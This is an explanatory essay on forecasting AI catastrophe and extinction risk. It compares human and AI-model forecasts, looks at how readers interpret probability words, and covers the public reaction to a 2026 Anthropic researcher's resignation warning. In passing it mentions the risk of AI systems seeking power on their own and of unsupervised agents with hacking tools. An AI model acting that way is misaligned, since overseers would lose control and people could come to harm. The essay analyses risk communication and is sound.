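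"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a separate set of forecasts and found that the median for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the actual 40.7%. The median was also close on a test of AI research skills. But it was about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where errors are more worrying.

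Todd's table lists no harms. Forecasts about AI's effects on the wider world have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large changes to GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A personal analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found a similar split in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So it would be a mistake to multiply people's estimates of catastrophe by the factor by which they underestimated test scores.

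A mistake about capability can still make a forecaster's estimate of harm too low, if the forecaster thinks the capability would be dangerous. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. An expert who gave those two figures and expected the abilities in twenty years would have to raise the estimate fivefold to stay consistent if they arrived in two. No benchmark result can show whether 1.5% is the right figure.

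The same reasoning applies to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which they raised to more than 1.5% on the assumption that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070. Their record on AI progress suggests that they underestimated the chance of this, so by their own reasoning the estimate should move towards the higher figure. That could take it above one percent, but not as high as the experts' 3%. Raising it further would require showing that the superforecasters are also wrong about what powerful AI would do.

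The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had predicted that an AI solution to a famous maths problem would barely change their estimates. A person who failed to foresee such a solution can therefore admit the mistake and keep almost the same estimate of the risk.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence either way. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at only 0.02%, so both groups thought it almost certain that none would have happened by now.

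### Asking AI models for the probability

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), an online dashboard that shows what AI models predict about catastrophes. At launch it used four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute chose them by their scores on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one model from each family. Every week, each model searches the web and gives probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard reports the median of their answers.

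*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute's announcement, compares the results with those of the LEAP experts, who had answered similar questions in May and June. A global catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome | AIRO models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
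| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models and the experts are both below one percent for 2030 and above it for 2050. They differ mainly about AI. Subtracting the AI figure for 2050 from the figure for any cause leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. (Subtracting medians in this way gives only a rough comparison.)

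For AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave answers between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5 was well below them.

That agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on much of the same text.

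The dashboard also gives conditional forecasts. Each model predicts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than predicted. For a result at the 75th percentile of their predictions, the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high. Applying that factor to the median forecast would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### Whether short-run skill carries over

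The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for taking these forecasts seriously partly on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict real events. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is certain and right every time scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special preparation. Someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

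The top system in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Wilson reports supporting evidence from the FutureEval contest, where the professionals' lead over the best bots fell from about 20 points per question to 0.26 in a year, although the top four individuals were all human.

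Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections in *Not So Fast* are sound. The superforecasters last took part in 2024. They rarely updated their forecasts and mostly worked alone, although earlier research found that they do better in teams. The AI systems answered different and more recent questions, and the institute warns that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

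For AI risk, the kind of question forecasters were tested on matters more than small differences in their scores. ForecastBench covers questions about share prices, conflict data and events on prediction markets, among others. It can score only questions that have already resolved, while AIRO's main forecasts extend to 2050 and 2100. Scores also barely distinguish between forecasts of rare events. If no catastrophe happens next year, a model that gave it a 0.47% chance and a model that gave it a 0.01% chance will have Brier scores that differ by about 0.00002.

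The forecasts on the dashboard also require conditional forecasting, which AI systems have done badly. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 depends heavily on judgments about how powerful AI might become and what would follow in each case. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

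The other weak skill is forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But the forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. If AIRO's models share this bias, their risk estimates may be too low, for the same reason as the superforecasters'. The models could also be wrong about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and nobody knows in which direction.

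Most of the systems that matched superforecasters are more specialised than those the AIRO dashboard uses. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into parts, filters news for relevance and combines several models. AIRO uses general models with web search, and Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised ones.

### Whether the models repeat human estimates

An AI forecast is useful as a second opinion only if it adds something to the human estimates the model has read. On ordinary questions, models sometimes add very little. Good Judgment points out that when GPT-4.5 could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. Because the superforecasters' median was among those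 527, failing to beat the price does not prove that a forecaster copied it.

Human extinction has no market price. The nearest equivalents are published surveys and P(doom) figures, which AIRO's models can find online.

Language models may repeat published estimates even when they can't search the web. The 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* had no web access when they answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Longer reasoning hardly changed their estimates, as one would expect if the number came from memory. The study concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

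Simple copying does not explain some of its results. The models' median of 10% matches neither the median (5%) nor the mean (16.2%) of the researchers who answered the same question. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Better models may understand the danger better, or they may have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI.

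AIRO's models estimated 6% for 2050, three times the LEAP experts' 2%, so they did not simply repeat the experts either. But a model could reach 6% without any independent analysis, by averaging LEAP's 2% with a 10% estimate from another source.

Researchers could test this by training a model on text without any published estimates of AI risk and then asking it the same questions. That would be expensive, but the dashboard updates every week, so anyone can check more cheaply whether the models' figures move towards the experts' when a new LEAP survey comes out and little else has changed.

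## How people understand stated probabilities and confidence

Readers can misunderstand even a well-founded forecast. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that issued the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

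Kent reserved the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody can estimate, and decided never to strengthen or weaken it with an adjective. He applied the same rule, which few readers know, to "could", "may" and "might".

Kent first matched numbers to 11 phrases for events whose odds analysts could estimate, but decided that the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and started again with five bands. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take about five percentage points. Kent departed from this in a note beside the chart, which explains a similar phrase as "five percent or less". Some colleagues objected that the chart gave language a false precision, much as critics of P(doom) did in 2026. Kent called these colleagues "poets" and sided with the "mathematicians", but admitted that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise writer's meaning.

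A CIA questionnaire on 41 expressions of probability found satisfactory agreement about what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not about "possible" or "might". Policy offices consistently gave the expressions lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did, as the State Department had in 1951. An analyst who warns officials in words alone may therefore sound less worried than intended.

### Fixed vocabularies and where one percent falls

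Governments and scientists have since adopted official vocabularies for expressing probability. American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s, according to a UK Government news story. The current version is in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale, set out in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

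| Scale | Lowest term | Next term up | Where 1% falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Probably not: 20–40% | Below the lowest term |
| ODNI | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | At the bottom of the lowest term |
| UK Government | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Inside the lowest term |
| Mastrandrea and colleagues | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Extremely unlikely: 0–5% | At the top of the lowest term |

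The climate panel's terms overlap. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% and "unlikely" means 0–33%, so an event with a 0.5% chance fits four of them.

The choice of scale can hide or reveal the disagreement about AI. The XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. On the climate panel's scale, 3% is "extremely unlikely" and 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", but on the British scale both are a "remote chance". The American directive has a phrase for 3%, "almost no chance", but none for 0.38%.

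The UK Government prefers to express probabilities in words because numbers would make most intelligence judgments look more precise than they are. This is sensible when little depends on the exact figure. But "remote chance" covers both 4% and one in a million, and a 4% risk of extinction means 40,000 times as many expected deaths as a one-in-a-million risk.

### How readers interpret the words

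An official definition helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the climate panel's definitions with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could also open the official table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each probability phrase.

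| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without a range in the text | Median reading with a range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range beside the words, the median reader did not distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly. Printing the range in the sentence helped more, and reduced the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%. Even then, at least half the readers put "very unlikely" at 17% or more, although the range in front of them stopped at 10%. (One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a confusing double negative, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.)

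People in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, also interpret the climate panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intends, and printed ranges help them too. Readers would probably misinterpret a report on AI in the same way. It is harder to say how badly they would misinterpret a term for less than one percent, because Budescu and colleagues did not test "exceptionally unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret such terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, which could affect how they read a term applied to extinction.

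How people interpret a stated probability also depends on how the event is described. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. They suspected that the vagueness of the event contributed to the difference, though the two sentences also differed in other ways. They advise authors to define events precisely, but most P(doom) figures are given without a precise definition of the event.

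Two phrases can also suggest the same probability but leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants had to choose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. When the sentence described the flood as "unlikely", 91% chose a reason why it would not happen. When it described "a small probability" of a flood, only 43% did, although both phrases suggested a probability of between 15% and 20%.

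In another experiment, 802 people read a forecast about global warming of 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the forecast used the word "unlikely" for this much warming, 59 when it used "a small probability" and 62 when it used "a 10–33% probability". The wording did not significantly affect how concerned people were. In a later experiment, the effect on perceived agreement was weak or absent when the forecast exceeded what people already expected.

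Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1% could write "it is unlikely that AI will cause extinction" or "there is a small probability that AI will cause extinction". The first might suggest that the writer disagrees with other experts. Juanchich and colleagues recommend wording like the second to show readers how much climate scientists agree. AI experts disagree about extinction, so wording that suggests they agree would create a different false impression.

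### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

According to a CIA article, Richard Helms, then the head of American intelligence, accepted after a critical government study in 1971 that analysts often failed to acknowledge uncertainty. He added that when they did acknowledge it, "for this consumers seldom show gratitude". Experiments with the public suggest that how much people mind uncertainty depends on how writers express it.

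Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

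| What they read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers, while the verbal statement reduced both. In a second experiment, the verbal statement reduced trust in the number but not in the writers.

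People may have disliked the statement's vagueness about how far off the estimate might be more than its use of words. By the same reasoning, Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate might reduce trust more on its own than alongside a range of 10–20%. Nobody in these experiments was reading about AI, so this is a guess.

Stating uncertainty might affect trust in forecasts differently from trust in statistics about the present, because everyone knows that the future is uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% made the number seem slightly less trustworthy at most, and did not affect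 how people saw its source. In the second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range had a similarly small effect on trust in projections of deaths. However, Kerr and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing projected COVID-19 deaths as a range.

The ranges in these experiments were narrow compared with those for AI. The highest figure was 10% above the lowest in the unemployment text and 3.4 times the lowest in the hospital text. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' final estimates differed by a factor of up to 20,000. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference, but that doesn't give us reason to expect readers to accept a range thousands of times wider.

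In these experiments people read about one source that was unsure of its figure, not two groups of experts who openly disagreed. Suppose a report says that the risk of extinction from AI is "between 0.4% and 3%". That range could come from a single panel that cannot decide, or from superforecasters who say 0.4% and AI experts who say 3%, with neither group accepting the other's reasons. Readers who learn that the range hides a dispute may trust the report less, or believe whichever group they already preferred. Someone who has to report the XPT therefore can't rely on the results for numerical ranges for reassurance.

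### Three parts of confidence

Readers also cannot tell from a range why it is wide. Official guidance therefore separates likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how well founded that judgment is). ODNI forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how governments decide under uncertainty, divide confidence into three parts: the evidence behind an estimate, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. These parts can vary separately. For a fair coin, the evidence for 50% is excellent, nobody disagrees, and no research before the toss would change the estimate. If the coin has an unknown bias, everyone's best estimate may still be 50%, but the evidence is poor and a few practice tosses could change the estimate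 a lot.

The third part matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. Suppose a government's advisers put a risk at 1%, and a study due next year will either raise that to 10% or lower it to 0.1%. For the estimate to be consistent, the chance of the higher result must be about 9%:

0.09 × 10% + 0.91 × 0.1% ≈ 1%

An adviser who reports only "1%, low confidence" has not told the government whether further study could change the estimate. If it could, and the danger is years away, the government might reasonably wait for the results before imposing an expensive restriction, but waiting would gain nothing if no study could change the estimate.

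The evidence on extinction from AI is thin and opinions vary widely, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that people do not expect their estimates to change much in the near future. An official who saw only the words "low confidence" might wrongly assume that a few more years of research would settle the matter.

The official systems each cover only some of these parts. The UK Government has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. This system covers the evidence and, in part, future change, but has no separate category for reasonable disagreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues base confidence on the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts, but leave out how far new information could move an estimate.

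The climate panel is also stricter about when authors may give a likelihood, and normally expects them to have high confidence first. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to say so without giving a likelihood. Extinction from AI would probably fall into this category. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so an IPCC author could not follow Alexander in giving 50% to a question they know nothing about.

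These rules have caused problems even in climate science. *Confident, likely, or both* describes criticism that the panel's authors applied them inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends a proposal to combine confidence and likelihood more systematically, which a critic had advised the panel not to adopt.

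Some combinations of probability and confidence sound absurd. A paper from the American National Intelligence University gives the example of analysts who write that one country "almost certainly will invade" another tomorrow, then add that they have low confidence in this judgment. Giving an estimate below one percent with low confidence creates the same problem, because the estimate implies near certainty that the event will not happen and "low confidence" seems to withdraw it. The combination makes sense only if the forecaster explains which part of confidence is low, for example by saying that the evidence is thin and that one new result could multiply the estimate by ten.

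### Very small probabilities

According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. For example, the same person may buy a lottery ticket and drive without a seat belt. This makes it hard to predict whether a reader will exaggerate a 1% chance of extinction or treat it as zero. Wording also affects how people respond. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest stating both.

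Percentages with several zeros are also easy to get wrong. According to a guide to the British government's national risk assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials may set aside a risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. The guide gives this as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, instead of 0.001%, so people whose job is to assess risks got the figure wrong by a factor of 100. In the XPT's public test, the median answer in percentages and the median answer in odds differed by far more than that.

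Governments can avoid relying on instinct by setting a threshold in advance. Another guide from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry says the assessment should include a hazard only if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) chance of happening in the next five years. A 1% chance over the same period would be 200 times that threshold.

By this standard, the XPT's two groups disagree about whether extinction from AI is likely enough to include. The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030, made about eight years ahead, was 0.02%. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 in 8,000 over five years, which is high enough to include. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or about 1 in 1.6 million over five years, which is below the threshold. But their forecast of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 4,100 for each five-year period, so they expect the risk to pass the threshold later in the century. An assessment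 covering only the next five years would leave it out until then.

The threshold does not apply to every danger from AI. For deliberate threats such as terrorism, the guide requires credible intelligence that someone has the intent and capability to attack, and sets no minimum probability. It isn't obvious whether an AI system that seeks power on its own is a hazard or a threat. The first guide also lets officials put a risk under review when there is too little evidence to assess it. An official who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor could leave out extinction from AI for that reason, without judging it improbable.

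## How the public and governments have received AI risk estimates

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

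Coxon's warning did not include a probability. Evan Hubinger replied the same night that Coxon was correct, and gave more than 10% as his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added that the company's more senior employees were generally more worried.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture when he left the company in May 2024. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about a million people saw his warning that "the world is in peril" in its first 48 hours.

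### How the press and the critics treated the number

People changed the claim as they repeated it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combined two of Hubinger's sentences. Its headline gives no deadline and, read literally, gives the chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than that it will. Cantrill attributed the 10% to Coxon as well as to Hubinger. Tom's Hardware put the figure in a headline and joked underneath that it was slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. Football odds draw on many past seasons, so the comparison made Hubinger's opinion look as if it were also based on past data.

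Coxon said that AI developers believe AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects that repetition can turn this statement into a date for the end of the world. A forecast that dangerous AI will exist by 2030 is much easier to defend than one that it will also overcome every safeguard by then.

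Critics blamed Hubinger's job title for much of the effect. Gold thinks that even journalists mistake a percentage from someone with such a title for an expert estimate. Shendruk similarly argues that such a number is backed by the speaker's reputation but no data. Hubinger had written "I personally think", but people can easily drop a disclaimer when they repeat a number. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", yet lists of P(doom) values still include Hinton's 10–20%.

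Other critics wanted evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon produced no documents, described no specific failures and proposed no law. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. But Coxon was making a forecast. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. Documents cannot prove a forecast like this, so it is fairer to ask for his reasons.

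### Whether insiders have a duty to speak

If an engineer at an aircraft company privately thought a new plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, the passengers would want to know, even if the engineer could not show them a calculation. Hubinger's defenders can make the same argument about AI, except that the risk falls on everyone and nobody agreed to take it. If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in public than in private, silence also misleads governments about what the developers believe.

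Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Hubinger honest for stating the problem openly while he continues to work on it. VandeHei and Allen concede that nobody can check such vague warnings, but think members of Congress need to know that the people who build AI think a catastrophe is possible. Despite her complaints, Forlini wants to hear from credible insiders and thinks Coxon may have made it easier for others to speak.

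Cantrill also starts from a duty. He argues that experts who raise an alarm must justify it, because the public has to take experts on trust. The two duties are compatible, since someone can disclose a frightening belief and also explain the reasons for it. In his short reply, Hubinger disclosed his belief but didn't explain the reasons for it.

### What makes a speaker credible

VandeHei and Allen consider it reckless to ignore people who have seen models that the public has not. Seeing those models does help people predict what AI will soon be able to do. But whether AI could kill everyone also depends on diseases, power grids and how governments react, and Cantrill points out that Coxon is not an expert on critical infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019. Youth is the weaker objection, because nobody has decades of experience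 with systems this new. The lack of subject knowledge matters more, and this is consistent with the forecasting record, in which experts predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters did but were no more accurate overall.

Financial interest is easier to check. Anthropic employees receive their shares after six months, and Coxon told Axios that he left after four. He said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Others who resigned over safety had mostly worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares already. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, although the 10% estimate came from Hubinger, who kept his job. Coxon's sacrifice is no evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

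Several colleagues supported the warning. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Zeteo collected statements from others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Their opinions are not independent, because these people work together and read the same research. Cantrill thinks Coxon probably picked up the fear from someone else, and that the number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence.

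Lichtenberg calls the same process an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are no reason to trust Coxon more or less than Sharma.

An insider's warning should raise a listener's estimate only if the insider would have been less likely to give it in a safe world. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 1%. The listener thinks an insider would speak out with 80% probability if disaster lay ahead, and with 40% probability if it did not, because of commercial motives or worried friends. After the warning, the estimate should be:

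(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2%

If the insider had no such motives and would give a false alarm only 8% of the time, the same warning would raise the estimate to about 9%. Suspicion about motives can remove most of a warning's value as evidence, but it cannot make the warning evidence that AI is safe. The figures also assume that the warning is new information to the listener. Someone who already knew that many AI researchers hold such views should have changed their estimate very little in September 2026.

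### Marketing and favourable regulation

Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real but argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warning about them can also serve as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors who hear that a technology could end civilisation may conclude that it is powerful enough to justify the price. Serazio counts the fears of Coxon and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as part of the sales pitch whether or not they intend it.

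Evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's lost shares, does not show whether warnings help the companies commercially. The evidence on that question is mixed. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the episode might complicate Anthropic's share sale. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports that their themes are empowerment and efficiency, so the companies seem to use paid advertising to promise help with everyday tasks. However, those commercials are aimed at customers, and investors may respond to different messages.

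The computer scientist Cal Newport suspects that AI companies are driven more by ideology than by salesmanship. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the fear is really about a narrow class of agents, those that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, and that they continue because many of their leaders believe superintelligence will save or destroy the world. He may underestimate the commercial motive, since investors are also paying for what agents might do in future.

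Critics of the companies also suspect them of wanting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. This suspicion fits VandeHei and Allen's description of the companies as practically begging for regulation or a global pause while continuing at full speed. But Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that it lobbied against regulation, including a proposal to make companies' own safety policies mandatory, and mostly did not support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. If he is right, it is less likely that Anthropic warns in order to be regulated, but its public warnings also look less sincere.

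Readers of Newport's essay argued over whether regulation would help the largest companies. One thought the cost of building leading models already keeps almost everyone out. Another replied that a smaller company can buy computing power but would struggle to build a specialised legal department. The effect probably depends on the rule. A licence that requires expensive paperwork favours large companies, while a limit on training the most powerful models would mainly restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals. A company's position on a specific bill is therefore better evidence of its motives than a general call for regulation.

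### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Others made the same complaint in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who accept the extinction claims uncritically will miss economic and social disruption. Shendruk pointed to a database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, including a fraud that used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

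*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms.

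This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. But parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money, so a government could neglect fraud or biased software even if every voter still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave this possibility open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A better test would compare the time and money institutions gave to present harms before and after September 2026.

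The opposite effect is also possible. Newport rejects the Anthropic researchers' fear of superintelligence, but their statements made him angry enough to suggest that Congress should act against the risky agents that already exist.

### How much one event can change people's estimates

The Hoes and Gilardi experiments used headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a longer encounter, at Harvard in March 2026. The audience heard Nate Soares speak for 13 minutes, then a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, then questions. The survey asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. These are the results for the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched:

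| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, so the median could move only by whole bands, and it rose by 20 percentage points from midpoint to midpoint. The mean rose by about six points. Most people (54 of 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

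An hour of discussion raised confidence by 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale. Among those who had known only a little about the subject, it raised confidence by 0.8 points and also increased worry. These changes could be a reasonable response to good arguments, but a skilled speaker with bad arguments might produce the same result.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in a sympathetic audience or answering the same questions twice. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the true shift was smaller. Soares has an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of the study. The lowest band was "under 5%", so the data cannot show whether the event moved anyone across the one-percent line.

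### What the polls asked

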